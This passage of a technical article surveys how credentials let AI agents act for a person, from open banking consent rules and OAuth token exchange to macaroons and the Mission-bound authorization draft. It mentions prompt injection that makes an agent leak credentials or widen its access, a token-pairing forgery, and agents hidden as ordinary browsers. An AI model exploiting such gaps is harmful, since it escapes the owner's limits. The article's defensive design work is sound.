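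The interface is more useful to clients than to owners. An agent can look up a grant only if it already has the grant's identifier. The designers left out a way to list all of a client's grants, partly to protect users' privacy. Only clients that can authenticate with a secret or key can use the interface, which may exclude an agent running on the owner's laptop. An owner who wants a complete list of what they have allowed would still need a page like Ping Identity's.

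The OpenID Foundation's members approved an early version of FAPI Grant Management in September 2021 by 66 votes to 2 (Jones, 2021, *Implementer's Draft of FAPI Grant Management Approved*). The 2023 text is still a draft, and work on it seems to have stalled, but parts of it are in use. A Swiss platform for sharing financial data requires a grant identifier with every token, according to SIX's *Grant Management* documentation. The identifier stays the same for the life of the consent, however often the tokens change. The platform also lets firms update an existing consent without a full new authorization. This saves customers trouble, but a platform that allows it needs clear rules on which changes are small enough.

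### What open banking rules require

Open banking is the best available precedent for a legal limit on standing access. Customers let other firms, such as budgeting app providers, read their bank accounts for months at a time, and regulators have had to decide how often customers must reconfirm their consent.

In the European Union, the time limit applies to proving identity. A customer who uses another firm to view account information must log in to the bank again at least every 180 days with strong authentication, usually two separate proofs such as a password and a phone. The interval was originally 90 days, but a 2022 European Commission regulation lengthened it from July 2023. The rule sets no maximum for the consent itself, so a customer who logs in again each time this is required can keep an app connected indefinitely.

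In the United Kingdom, customers who let a firm read their bank data no longer have to log in to the bank again every 90 days. Under changes that the Financial Conduct Authority made in 2021 and brought in the following year, the firm must instead ask them to reconfirm their consent every 90 days, and must stop reading the data if they don't.

Australia's Consumer Data Right directly limits how long consent lasts. An individual's consent lasts at most twelve months, but since 2023 business customers have been able to choose up to seven years for some kinds of sharing. The Australian shop owner could therefore authorize an accounting app for up to seven years.

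The European and British regulators both changed their rules because repeated bank logins were inconvenient and discouraged people from using the services. But not every lost customer was put off by the inconvenience. Some people drop out because they no longer want the app, which is what renewal is meant to allow, and others because they cannot find the bank's card reader. The British version removes the second problem by making renewal easier. However, a quick click is weaker evidence than a bank login that the customer reconsidered, and the firm asking for renewal has an interest in the customer saying yes.

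The three systems show that "renewing" an agent's permission can mean proving who the customer is, asking whether the customer still agrees, or starting a new consent. Requiring the shop owner to log in every 90 days confirms her identity, but it doesn't confirm that she still wants the agent to have that permission unless the authorization server also shows her what the agent may do.

### What does an expiry date stand for?

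A credential records the owner's date of 31 December but not the reason for it. She may expect the reconciliation to take until then. She may want to reconsider at the new year in case her circumstances have changed. Or her accounting service may disconnect all outside software at the end of the year, and she accepted that default.

If the expiry date is meant to mark the end of the job and the agent finishes early, on 20 November, its access should end that day, because the remaining 41 days serve no purpose. One proposal ties tokens to an approved task for this reason. If the job runs late, a short extension may be harmless, but the owner should still decide whether to grant it.

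If an expiry date was set because consent goes stale, the server should ask the owner again before renewing the credential. It should not renew just because the agent has behaved well, since the agent's conduct is no evidence of what the owner wants now. If the date is a security limit, the server can reasonably renew the credential without asking the owner, after checking that the agent's keys are safe and its software is up to date. Problems arise when a system treats one kind of expiry date as another, for instance when it renews a stale permission automatically because the token rules allow it.

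Current formats do not record what an expiry date is for. Watson's separate dates for the refresh token and the authorization would help, because they at least separate the credential's lifetime from the permission's. A field giving the reason for the date would be easy to add to a grant, but whoever sets the date would have to fill it in honestly.

### How often should the owner renew?

Requiring frequent renewal ends permissions that people have forgotten. The shop owner may sell the business, change accountants or stop using the agent without revoking its permission. A grant that expires after 90 days limits the harm even if she forgets about it, whereas revocation protects only people who notice a problem and know where to revoke the permission. Renewal also gives her a regular occasion to narrow the terms.

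Shorter permissions, however, mean more renewal requests. Suppose the owner eventually uses twelve agents, each with access to five services, for a total of 60 grants. If each grant needs renewal every 90 days, she gets about 243 requests a year, or one every day and a half, and nearly all of them repeat what she approved last time. Like the marketing analyst in South's example, she may soon approve them without looking. An unread approval may be worse than none, because the record shows that she consented last Tuesday even though her last real decision was in the spring.

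Renewing annually cuts the number of requests to 60, but a forgotten agent could then keep posting for most of a year. It seems better to set different periods for different actions. Permission to read last quarter's invoices could last for the whole job, while permission to post corrections could need renewal every month. The owner would then see fewer requests, and each would concern something that can cost her money. One permission would need separate lifetimes for different actions, which is the problem Ben raised about Watson's draft.

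The content of the request matters too. If it only asks "Do you still allow this agent to post corrections?", she may say yes without much thought. A page stating that the agent posted 14 corrections last month, totalling $2,310, and has not opened the ledger since the 20th gives her facts to base the decision on. She might see that the work has finished and let the permission end.

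## How does a credential show that an agent acts for someone?

The owner's renewal page can show that the agent posted 14 corrections only if the accounting service can distinguish the agent's entries from hers. If the agent logs in with her password, the service identifies only the owner and records the agent's entries as hers. Security engineers call this impersonation. Under delegation, the agent acts for the owner under its own identity, and the service can identify both of them.

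Ordinary OAuth can already show that a single agent acts for someone. The bookkeeping token shown earlier named the owner in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same arrangement. The owner's sixth term is harder to meet because it lets a sub-agent read invoices but not post corrections. If the bookkeeping agent handed over its own token, the sub-agent could also post corrections, and the service would record the sub-agent's actions as the bookkeeping agent's work.

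### Trading one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard of January 2020 also known as RFC 8693, lets a client trade one token for another. For a sub-agent called `invoice-reader`, the exchange could go like this:

1. The bookkeeping agent passes its token to the sub-agent, which also has a token that proves its own identity.
2. The sub-agent sends both to the authorization server. The first is the subject token, which shows whose permission is at stake, and the second is the actor token, which shows who wants to act. It asks only for `invoices.read`.
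3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this sub-agent may act for the owner.
4. If so, it issues a new token for the sub-agent to present to the accounting service.

The relevant claims in the old token might be:

```json
{
  "sub": "shop-owner-4471",
  "client_id": "bookkeeping-agent",
  "scope": "invoices.read corrections.post",
  "may_act": { "sub": "invoice-reader" }
}
```

And in the new one:

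```json
{
  "sub": "shop-owner-4471",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "bookkeeping-agent" }
  }
}
```

The owner remains the subject throughout. `may_act` identifies a party that is eligible to act for her, `act` identifies the party acting now, and an `act` nested inside another identifies an earlier actor. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the server leaves out `act` and the new token shows only the owner.

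`may_act` covers only half of the sixth term. It identifies the sub-agent but can't specify what the sub-agent may do, so the server needs a separate rule to refuse a request for `corrections.post`. It also requires somebody to know the sub-agent's name when the first token is issued, which isn't possible if the agent creates sub-agents as it needs them.

The nested record has little effect on access decisions either. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) points out that the standard treats earlier actors as "informational only". A service decides based on the owner and the current actor. If the accounting service had blocked the bookkeeping agent for making mistakes, it would still accept the sub-agent's token, even though the token names the blocked agent. The record would help someone investigating afterwards.

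The credential might also be false. Sweeney describes a weakness disclosed to the IETF's OAuth working group in February 2026, in which a compromised program combines a subject token and an actor token from different jobs. Suppose the invoice reader works for both the shop owner and a café owner. An attacker pairs the café owner's token with the actor token that the reader obtained for the shop's job. The server then signs a token for a delegation that never took place. Checking `may_act` would not catch this, because the café owner's token legitimately names the same reader.

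### Three linked credentials

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the layer that adds user login to OAuth. The user logs in with an OpenID provider, such as Google, registers the agent there, and then issues a delegation token. The agent then holds three credentials.

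| Credential | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User ID token | The user's identity, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's identifier and, optionally, its capabilities, limitations and documentation |
| Delegation token | The user's permission, its limits and expiry, where to check for revocation, and references to the other two tokens |

The user signs the delegation token, which can refer to other tokens by their hashes, short fingerprints computed from each token's contents. If someone replaces the agent-ID token with another agent's, the hash no longer matches and the service should refuse the request. The same check would catch the mismatched café token, if the service performs it.

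South and colleagues allow a delegation to refer to either a hash of the user's ID token or her account. The choice matters for permission that lasts until December. A hash ties the delegation to one ID token, and her next login produces a new token with a different hash. A reference to her account would last longer.

The signature is meant to show that the user knowingly granted the listed permissions, which seems optimistic. Few shop owners have a signing key, so software would probably keep one for them and sign when they press a button. A valid signature would then prove that the software used the owner's key, but not that the owner had read the terms.

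Making the agent visible also lets a service account for the agent's limitations. South and colleagues describe a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's own credentials. The portal gives the agent a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment, which it cannot process, so it makes its diagnosis from the text alone. If the agent had presented an agent-ID token stating this limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

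The OpenID provider, however, could see which services each agent contacts and build a profile of the agent's user. South and colleagues consider an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements in a World Wide Web Consortium format. A holder can present one without involving the issuer each time, and can disclose only what a service needs. Verifiable credentials would reduce the tracking, but OAuth software has better support for refreshing and revoking tokens, so South and colleagues suggest combining the two.

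South and colleagues specify what each token is for and what it should contain, but they do not define a complete message format that two companies could implement independently. They illustrate the design with four scenarios, ranging from web browsing to two agents planning an event. They report no experiments, so the paper gives no evidence on whether services would check the links correctly or users would understand what they sign.

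### Turning instructions into access rules

South and colleagues also want users to state their limits in ordinary language. They distinguish resource limits, such as which folders an agent may open, from task limits, such as "draft a financial report". Conventional software can enforce a resource limit reliably because it can list the folders. Task limits are harder to reduce to a list, and a language model that interprets them afresh for each action may misread them or fall for hidden instructions. So South and colleagues would use the model once, to write rules that ordinary software then enforces:

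1. A user writes that the agent may read and write the project Alpha folders but not the financial ones.
2. A language model turns this into a policy that lists the project's folders and denies access to `financials2023`.
3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary, and approves it.

The rules then hold even if an attacker later deceives the agent. But the user's instruction applied to financial folders in general, and the policy covers only one. If a colleague creates `financials2024` inside the project folder next month, the policy may let the agent access it. South and colleagues recognise that policies can become outdated as circumstances change, that users may miss subtle translation errors, and that an attacker could target the translation itself. They leave the robustness of the translation to future work.

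In the shop owner's case, the translation could produce rules about July-to-September invoices and $500 corrections. The term "only to reconcile that quarter's accounts" would be harder to translate because it limits the task. South and colleagues would keep such a term as guidance for the agent, with the resource rules as a safety net.

### Recording the chain

Several later proposals describe the tokens in more detail. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) adds claims that identify the agent's model, provider and running instance, and whoever delegated to it. This is one author's proposal, despite the version number. A `delegation_chain` claim lists each step with the delegator, the recipient, the time and the scopes. Services must check that the recipient of one step is the delegator of the next, that they trust the issuer of each step, and that no step adds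 scopes. For the sixth term, the first entry would record the owner's delegation to the bookkeeping agent, and the second would record the bookkeeping agent's delegation to the invoice reader.

The chain is optional, however. The required claim, `delegator_sub`, names only the most recent delegator, which for the invoice reader is the bookkeeping agent. A token could therefore meet the minimum requirements for delegation without showing that the permission began with the shop owner. Signatures on the individual steps are also optional, and without them the service has to trust whoever assembled the chain.

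Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include AWS, OpenAI and Okta, treat an agent as a workload, the term engineers use for a running program that needs its own identity. Each agent gets one stable identifier and short-lived credentials to prove it. It obtains a user's permission through ordinary OAuth, with no new claims. The language model must never see the credentials, since hidden instructions could make it reveal them. If the user types "yes" to the agent during a task, that isn't authorization by itself. The agent must also get the authorization server to record the user's approval, for example through a prompt on the user's phone.

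Version 03 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, dated July 2026, does not specify how the agent converts a task into a list of required permissions. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft and, according to the draft's status page, replaced it with a working-group document. Adoption gives it better prospects than most drafts. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation, including his own, which is at version 00 (July 2026).

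Sweeney puts a delegation server between agents and services. The owner deposits her OAuth tokens there, and the bookkeeping agent receives only a delegation token, which identifies her in the `sub` claim and the agent in the `act` claim. It also lists the permitted operations in the structured format of Rich Authorization Requests and refers to a stored record of the owner's consent. The delegation token should last 15 minutes and may not exceed an hour. When the agent needs an invoice, it sends the delegation token to the server, which checks it, fetches the invoice with the owner's OAuth token, and returns the result.

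If the agent delegates to the invoice reader, the server must check that the reader's permissions are a strict subset of the agent's. The server then signs a receipt that links the two tokens and names both agents, which is meant to prevent false pairings like the one in the café example. When the owner revokes a delegation, the server must invalidate its token within one second and everything derived from that token within five. These are draft requirements, and Sweeney reports no measurements of a server meeting them.

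This arrangement blurs the distinction between impersonation and delegation. Accounting services that don't support Sweeney's protocol receive an ordinary OAuth token from the delegation server. The server can identify the agent behind each request, but the token identifies only the owner and the server that holds her credential. To block the invoice reader, the accounting service would have to go through the delegation server. Sweeney plans direct support for services that adopt the protocol, whose tokens would also name the agent.

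### Narrowing a credential without asking

Token Exchange and Sweeney's protocol need a server to issue the sub-agent's token. With attenuation by the holder, the bookkeeping agent instead derives a narrower credential from the one it already holds, without contacting anyone. The agent can add limits but can't remove them.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash. This is a function that computes a fingerprint from a message and a secret key. Someone without the key can't compute the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the key. Suppose the accounting service has a secret key K. With H as the keyed hash, it could build a macaroon for the bookkeeping agent as follows:

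```
s0 = H(K,  "ledger 4471")
s1 = H(s0, "before 1 January 2027")
```

It gives the agent the two lines of text and the signature s1, but not K or s0. The agent then adds the owner's sixth term:

```
s2 = H(s1, "action = read")
```

It passes all three lines of text and s2 to the invoice reader, and keeps s1 to itself. When the reader presents the macaroon, the accounting service starts from K, recomputes each signature in turn, and compares the last one with s2. It also checks that every condition holds.

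If the reader deletes "action = read" so that it can post corrections, it needs the matching signature, s1, which it cannot compute from s2. The reader can only add conditions. A condition can also require proof from another service, such as a statement from the auditor's system that no review is open.

A macaroon can show the service that somebody narrowed the permission, but not who is using it. Anyone who has the text and s2 can read the invoices, unless a further condition requires the holder to prove that it is the invoice reader.

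Anyone who checks a macaroon also needs K, and anyone with K can create new macaroons. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that this makes every verifier a potential forger. The objection matters little when the accounting service both issues and checks its own macaroons, since it already controls the ledger. It does matter if the owner's bank and email provider must check the same credential, because each could then forge permission to use the others.

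Public-key signatures remove the need to share a secret. The issuer signs with a private key, and others verify with a public key that can't create signatures. User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCAN) build chains by placing one signed token inside another. According to Prakash, the size of these chains grows with the square of the number of steps. Biscuit, another successor, appends signed blocks to a single token. Each block contains a public key, and the holder signs the next block with the matching private key. The blocks can contain rules in Datalog, a small logic language, so a service can check amounts and dates as well as a list of actions.

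*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes *delegation capability tokens* for agents that hand work to one another. The tokens build on macaroons, so each agent could pass on a narrower version of its authority. Prakash calls the work a position paper with no protocol or reference implementation.

### A protocol with measurements

Prakash built and tested a design, the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP). It uses a signed JSON token for a single step and Biscuit for longer chains. In a chain, the first block contains the original permission, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of further delegations. Each agent that passes on work appends a block that names the recipient, narrows the permission and gives a reason. The last agent may add a block with the cost and a fingerprint of its result. For the bookkeeping job, the second block would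 name the invoice reader, allow it to read invoices, and give a reason such as "collect July invoices for reconciliation".

Prakash justifies AIP partly by claiming that Token Exchange leaves no record of the original chain. That claim is overstated, because nested `act` claims can record the chain. AIP makes more use of the record, since it requires the service to check the limits in every block, not just the latest.

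He measured the cost on one Apple computer:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a single-step token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Checking a chain with five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Extra time for a tool call over a local connection | 0.22 ms for a single-step token, 0.18 ms for a chain |
| Extra time for a two-agent task using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of about 2,749 ms |

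Each further delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, so a chain of five stays under 2.5 kilobytes. This overhead is trivial compared with the time a language model needs. The last figure is an average of only ten runs, and Prakash did not compare AIP with a working OAuth 2.1 system or test it across a real network.

His security test is less informative. He made 600 attempts in six categories, and AIP rejected them all. Ordinary signed JSON tokens stopped four of the categories but missed delegating more times than allowed and leaving the reason blank. AIP itself introduced the rules against both, so a format without those rules was bound to miss them. The rule about reasons also only requires some text, so an agent that gives "work" as its reason passes.

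The budget is also weaker than it looks because it limits each token separately. An agent with a $5 limit could give ten sub-agents $5 each, and all ten tokens would pass verification. Prakash leaves it to other software to limit total spending.

AIP version 1 also has no working revocation system and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. For a job that runs until December, the owner's software would have to keep signing new first blocks for her.

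### Does permission for one agent cover its sub-agents?

The shop owner settled the question of sub-agents in her sixth term, but suppose she had never mentioned them. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, a human agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. Circumstances may imply actual authority, but somebody who hires a bookkeeper has not automatically agreed to anyone the bookkeeper brings in.

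The technical proposals tend to take the opposite default and let an agent delegate further. In AIP, the first block allows three further delegations unless it sets a different depth. Sweeney suggests a maximum chain of five and lists events that require fresh consent, including a request for broader permissions and a change in the organisation that operates the agent. The list does not include passing narrower permissions to another agent. In an example from South and colleagues, one agent asks a second for financial data, the second replies with its understanding of the limits, and either the user or the first agent may approve that reply.

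This makes practical sense because many sub-agents are short-lived processes that the same company starts and stops within seconds. If the owner had to approve each one, she would have little basis for accepting one and refusing another.

But a narrower permission can still add risk. The bookkeeping agent may be allowed to read and post, and the invoice reader only to read, which is a narrower permission by any test in these drafts. But if a different company runs the reader, that company now has the names and debts of the shop's customers. Attenuation limits which actions are passed down the chain, but not how many parties see the data.

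A better default would cover sub-agents that the same operator runs and is responsible for, and require separate consent for an outside company. Sweeney's rule about a change of operator comes close, but the operator's name is an optional entry in a statement that the agent signs itself. An authorization server could verify the name through an established company identity. If it is still unclear whether the operator has changed, the server should ask the owner, because a new recipient justifies a prompt much more than another temporary process does.

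### When the user's yes doesn't decide

In some cases a different party has the right to decide. If the shop belongs to a chain, for example, its manager might want the agent to read invoices in the company's accounting system. The data belongs to the employer, so the manager's agreement on a consent page would not settle whether the agent may have it.

Cross App Access, which the login company Okta promotes, lets the employer's identity provider approve the connection. It builds on the *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, a draft of the IETF's OAuth working group that reached version 04 in May 2026. The exchange works roughly as follows:

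1. The manager logs in to the agent's application through the employer's identity provider, which issues a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the accounting system.
3. The identity provider checks the employer's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues a short-lived signed grant.
4. The application exchanges the grant for an access token at the accounting system's authorization server.

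Kasselman and colleagues note that this spares employees repeated logins when all the services trust the same identity provider. It also lets the employer approve or block connections in one place. Without it, each employee might click through a separate consent page.

The manager may never see a consent page, but the access token can still name her as the subject, as it would if she had approved the connection. Someone reading the token later could mistake the employer's policy for her consent. This may do little harm for company invoices, but it would matter more if the agent could read her messages, because her expectations there deserve weight even if the employer has the legal right to decide. Adding a claim to the token that identifies who approved the access would prevent the confusion.

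*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) moves the decision even further from individual approval. This individual draft by Carleton, who works at Anthropic, was at version 00 in August 2026. It is for platforms that run many agents for each customer. The authorization server that protects a service establishes trust in the platform's signing authority once for that customer. Each agent then presents a signed grant with an identifier that the platform never reassigns. The service can tell the agents apart, but the server's trust in the platform was established before most of them existed.

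The service itself can also refuse an agent. Even if an agent proves that a customer authorized it to buy paper from an online shop, the shop does not have to deal with it. The agent might strain the shop's servers, skip its advertisements or make purchases that customers later dispute.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working on a user's instructions has the same permissions as the user. In effect, Amazon asked for delegation, with the agent visible, while Perplexity defended something close to impersonation.

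Perplexity's argument has some appeal, because a shop that can refuse agents could shut out competitors to its own shopping assistant. But the customer can only pass on permissions that she has, and her account may not include the right to let software use it. She is also worse off if the agent doesn't identify itself, because the shop can't apply a lower spending limit to it, and if it orders 500 boxes of paper instead of five, the order history shows that she did it herself.

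Visible agents are easier to refuse, which gives their makers a reason to hide them. South and colleagues suggest that websites direct agents to a separate entrance where they can present credentials, much as sites already publish instructions for search engines in `robots.txt`. Agents can ignore that file because it is only a request. Makers would have more reason to send their agents to the entrance if shops offered reliable access there and published their rules for refusing agents.

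## Can a credential carry the task a person approved?

A service can identify both the bookkeeping agent and the owner it acts for, yet have no record of the job she gave it. Suppose she hires an accountant on 20 November and tells the agent in a chat message to drop the work. The authorization server never receives that message, so if the agent carries on, its tokens remain valid, its requests to read invoices remain within scope, and the accounting service keeps answering them.

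*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a gap that can't be seen by looking at any one part of OAuth. Each token can be valid and each request in scope while nothing checks whether the agent is still pursuing the task the user approved. Scopes and authorization details describe what the agent may access, but not the task that the access is for, and a token's serial number identifies only that token.

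McGuinness proposes the Mission, a lasting record of one approved task. The authorization server ties every token for the task to this record and stops issuing them once the Mission ends. His proposal is an individual Internet-Draft at version 00, dated 6 July 2026, and expires on 7 January 2027 unless he updates it.

### From a described job to a set of permissions

A Mission begins as a request and takes effect in six steps:

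1. The agent describes the job in a Mission Intent. It sends this straight to the authorization server, because other software could alter it on the way through the owner's browser.
2. The server works out which permissions the job needs and writes them as authorization details. McGuinness calls this list the Authority Set.
3. The owner logs in, reads the Authority Set, and accepts or refuses it.
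4. If she accepts, the server computes one hash of the Mission Intent and another of the Authority Set, and stores everything as an active Mission.
5. The agent receives access tokens that contain all or part of the Authority Set, together with a `mission` claim that refers to the stored record.
6. Whenever the agent asks for another token, the server first checks that the Mission is still active.

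For the shop owner's job, the Mission Intent could look like this:

```json
{
  "goal": "Reconcile the July-September accounts, correcting errors under $500.",
  "resources": ["https://accounts-data.example"],
  "constraints": [
    "Only invoices issued from July to September 2026.",
    "Corrections must total less than $3,000.",
    "No posting while an auditor's review is open."
  ],
  "success_criteria": ["Every invoice in the quarter matches a payment or a debt."],
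  "purpose": "urn:example:quarterly-reconciliation",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z"
}
```

The server might derive this Authority Set from it:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "mission_resource_access",
    "resource": "https://accounts-data.example",
    "actions": ["invoices.read"],
    "constraints": {
      "resource_issued_before": "2026-09-30T23:59:59Z",
      "resource_issued_after": "2026-07-01T00:00:00Z"
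    },
    "delegation": {
      "max_depth": 1,
      "allowed_delegates": [{ "sub": "invoice-reader" }]
    }
  },
  {
    "type": "mission_resource_access",
    "resource": "https://accounts-data.example",
    "actions": ["corrections.post"],
    "constraints": {
      "max_amount": { "amount": "499.99", "currency": "USD" }
    }
  }
]
```

Her terms fit the format fairly well, but they are an easy test because the draft's own running example is almost the same job, with a quarter's invoices, adjustments under $500 and an end date of 31 December. Even so, some of her terms appear only in the description.

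| The owner's term | Where it ends up | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices from July to September | Two date constraints | The accounting service |
| Corrections under $500 each | `max_amount` | The accounting service |
| Under $3,000 in total | Text in the Mission Intent | Nobody |
| Use only for reconciliation | `goal` and `purpose` | Nobody |
| No posting during an audit | Text in the Mission Intent | Nobody, unless the service defines its own constraint |
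| Sub-agent may read but not post | `delegation` on the first entry only | The authorization server |
| Ends on 31 December | `expires_at` | The authorization server |

In the second row, `max_amount` is a ceiling, so a value of 500.00 would allow a correction of exactly $500. McGuinness pairs the words "under $500" with a ceiling of 500.00, which is off by a cent, as the Rego framework's sample consent text was. He also doesn't say how the ceiling applies to a negative amount.

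This scheme handles the sixth term better than the delegation proposals that let agents pass on authority by default. An agent cannot pass on an entry that has no `delegation` field, so the permission to post stays with the bookkeeping agent even if nobody thinks about sub-agents. When present, the field limits the length of the delegation chain and can restrict who joins it, but it does not limit how many sub-agents the bookkeeping agent appoints at the first step.

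The draft deliberately omits running totals. McGuinness wanted every limit in it to have a named party that enforces it, and he leaves budgets to an experimental companion document on metering. The draft does offer a cap on the number of times the server issues tokens. In its example, the cap is 200 and each token lasts five minutes, so the agent gets at most 1,000 minutes of access, or under 17 hours, in eleven weeks. This limits how long the agent can work, but within any five-minute period it could post as many $450 corrections as the service would accept.

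The rows that rely on the accounting service also depend on it reading authorization details. If the service supports Missions but does not recognize a particular constraint, it must refuse the request. If it checks only scopes, it ignores the constraints.

### What the owner accepts, and what the hashes show

McGuinness requires the consent page to present the Authority Set in terms a person can understand, with the goal and the time limit as context. A page that shows only the goal does not comply. He argues that each server turns a goal into permissions in its own way, with no guarantee that the permissions match the goal. An owner who reads "reconcile the accounts" may expect the agent to look at invoices and report back, while the Authority Set also lets it post.

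The page must also separate the agent's wording from the server's, so that the agent cannot pass off its own text as a description of its permissions. The server should tell the owner which limits on the page will be enforced, and the $3,000 total would need a plain warning beside it.

Once she accepts, the server fixes both objects with hashes:

```
intent_hash    = SHA-256(issuer, "mission-intent", Mission Intent)
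authority_hash = SHA-256(issuer, "mission-authority-set", Authority Set)
```

The notation is simplified. The server first writes the three items as one JSON object in a standard form, so identical content always gives the same hash. Including the issuer prevents anyone from presenting the hash as another server's approval. If someone later raises the stored ceiling from 499.99 to 4,999.99, the Authority Set no longer matches its hash.

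There are two hashes because a service may receive the permissions without ever seeing the task, while an auditor may need to check only the task's wording. McGuinness acknowledges that neither hash shows that the owner understood what she read or that the page displayed it correctly. He leaves a record of the page itself to another companion draft.

The token's `mission` claim contains the Mission's identifier, its issuer and the authority hash, but not the goal, the purpose or the intent hash. Strictly speaking, the credential therefore carries the permissions and a reference that someone with access to the authorization server's records can look up, but not the task itself.

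Services receive the authority hash with every token, so if a server quietly rewrote the Authority Set, the new version would not match any hashes those services had kept. The intent hash, however, is stored in the same record as the goal, so a dishonest operator could rewrite the goal and recompute the hash. An auditor would notice only if they had an earlier copy from somewhere else.

The authority hash also doesn't identify which task the owner approved. If she sets up a second Mission with the same permissions to find out which products generate the most errors, both Missions will have the same authority hash, and only the Mission identifiers will distinguish their tokens.

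The stored record helps when an employer approves an agent's access on a manager's behalf, because it names the person who approved the Mission separately from the person the agent acts for. The token names only the person the agent acts for, so a service that needs the approver's identity has to request it separately.

### Checking a narrower token

The server often issues a token for part of a Mission, for example to let the invoice reader work on one month's invoices. It must then make sure the new entry permits no more than an approved one. Rich Authorization Requests has no general method for this comparison.

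McGuinness's subset rule applies three tests. The resource must be the same, or lie beneath an approved one if the approved entry allows that. Every action must fall within the approved actions. Every approved constraint must still be present and be no looser than before. Here are two candidate tokens for the invoice reader:

| Test | August only | July onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Same ledger service | Same ledger service |
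| Action | `invoices.read`, as approved | `invoices.read`, as approved |
| Issued after | 1 August, later than the approved 1 July | 1 July, as approved |
| Issued before | 31 August, earlier than the approved 30 September | Missing |
| Result | The server may issue it | The server must refuse |

The second candidate has no end date, so it would cover invoices from October and later, even though it might look like a simpler version of the approved entry. The rule makes this omission easy to catch because it treats a missing constraint as the loosest possible value.

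Comparing values works because the draft defines what counts as narrower for each of five common constraints: the maximum amount, the start and end issue dates, the tenant (the customer account that owns the data) and the domain of a message's recipient. A later start date is narrower, a later end date is wider, and a recipient at `mail.example.com` falls within `example.com`. Comparisons between different currencies always fail, even if 400 euros are worth less than $500, because the draft defines no conversion. A service that creates its own constraint must also define how to compare its values.

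The server cannot apply the test to some permissions. If an entry contains a Cedar policy and the server has no rule for comparing such policies, the server may pass the entry only to its original audience, exactly as the owner approved it. It must not narrow the entry or give it to a sub-agent.

These checks cover only the permissions. If the invoice reader collects August's invoices to compile a customer list for a mailing company, its token still passes every test in the table.

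### How a Mission ends

The server stops issuing tokens when the owner revokes the Mission or its end date passes. No token may expire after the Mission does, and the owner must be able to revoke the Mission without having any of its tokens. Access tokens the agent already has can still work until they expire, as with other kinds of OAuth revocation.

Her chat message of 20 November would therefore still have no effect. She, or software acting for her, has to notify the authorization server. But she has only one thing to revoke for the whole job, however many tokens and sub-agents it involves.

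Finishing the work doesn't end the Mission either. The base draft has only three states (active, revoked and expired), and the server may not use the success criteria to decide when to stop. If the agent matches the last invoice in November, its access continues until 31 December unless somebody acts. Other companion drafts cover some of these cases:

| Companion | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Mission Status | Ways to suspend, resume or complete a Mission, and to look up its state |
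| Mission Lifecycle Signals | Messages that tell services when a Mission's state changes |
| Mission Expansion | A successor Mission, with fresh approval, when the job needs more access |
| Mission Cross-Domain Projection | One step into another organisation's authorization server |

A deployment can implement the base draft without any of these. McGuinness cites them without version numbers or submission dates, so their status is less clear than the base draft's.

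An agent can also keep its access after a Mission ends by using ordinary tokens. If it still holds a grant that the owner gave it last spring, revoking the Mission does not revoke that grant. The accounting service can prevent this by accepting only tokens with a `mission` claim, but that would also lock out older software that doesn't use Missions.

### Why the goal has no force of its own

The object is built around a task, but the task is ignored when the agent acts. The goal influences the Authority Set before approval but grants nothing by itself. McGuinness is stricter about `purpose` and `success_criteria`. A server may show and store both, and may use the purpose for logging or separate policies, but it may not use either field to derive, widen or gate authority. Checking whether a particular action serves the task is a stated non-goal.

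Permissions are final at approval partly for security, so that injected text cannot enlarge them. If an agent could get wider access by restating its purpose, an attacker could use hidden instructions to make it do so.

This argument is convincing for widening access, but less so for narrowing it. A server that refused `corrections.post` to any job with the purpose "market research" would give an attacker no extra access. But the agent chooses the label, so it could avoid the refusal by calling its job "reconciliation". McGuinness partly dealt with this in an earlier version of the design, *Mission Bound OAuth Profile*, on his blog. He suggested that developers could register an application's purposes in advance, so that the authorization server could check each Mission against them. An application registered for bookkeeping could not then propose a marketing job. The July draft leaves this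 check out of the permissions it governs, which makes the rules simpler but loses a modest safeguard.

The other reason is that the draft governs only which tokens the server issues. McGuinness considers that enough for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens. For actions with serious consequences, he wants a second layer that checks each one as the agent attempts it. His *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* describes this layer, in which the Mission is a required input to each decision but the service's current policy still determines the outcome. The second layer could catch an agent that tries to read an October invoice. Neither layer would verify the agent's own explanation of why it wants a July invoice, which McGuinness treats as a separate problem.

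A Mission doesn't stop the agent from reading a July invoice to find out which customers pay late. But if the service logs the Mission identifier, as the draft recommends, an investigator can later compare the agent's requests with the goal the owner approved and ask why the agent opened the same customer's invoices forty times.

### One goal, several sets of permissions

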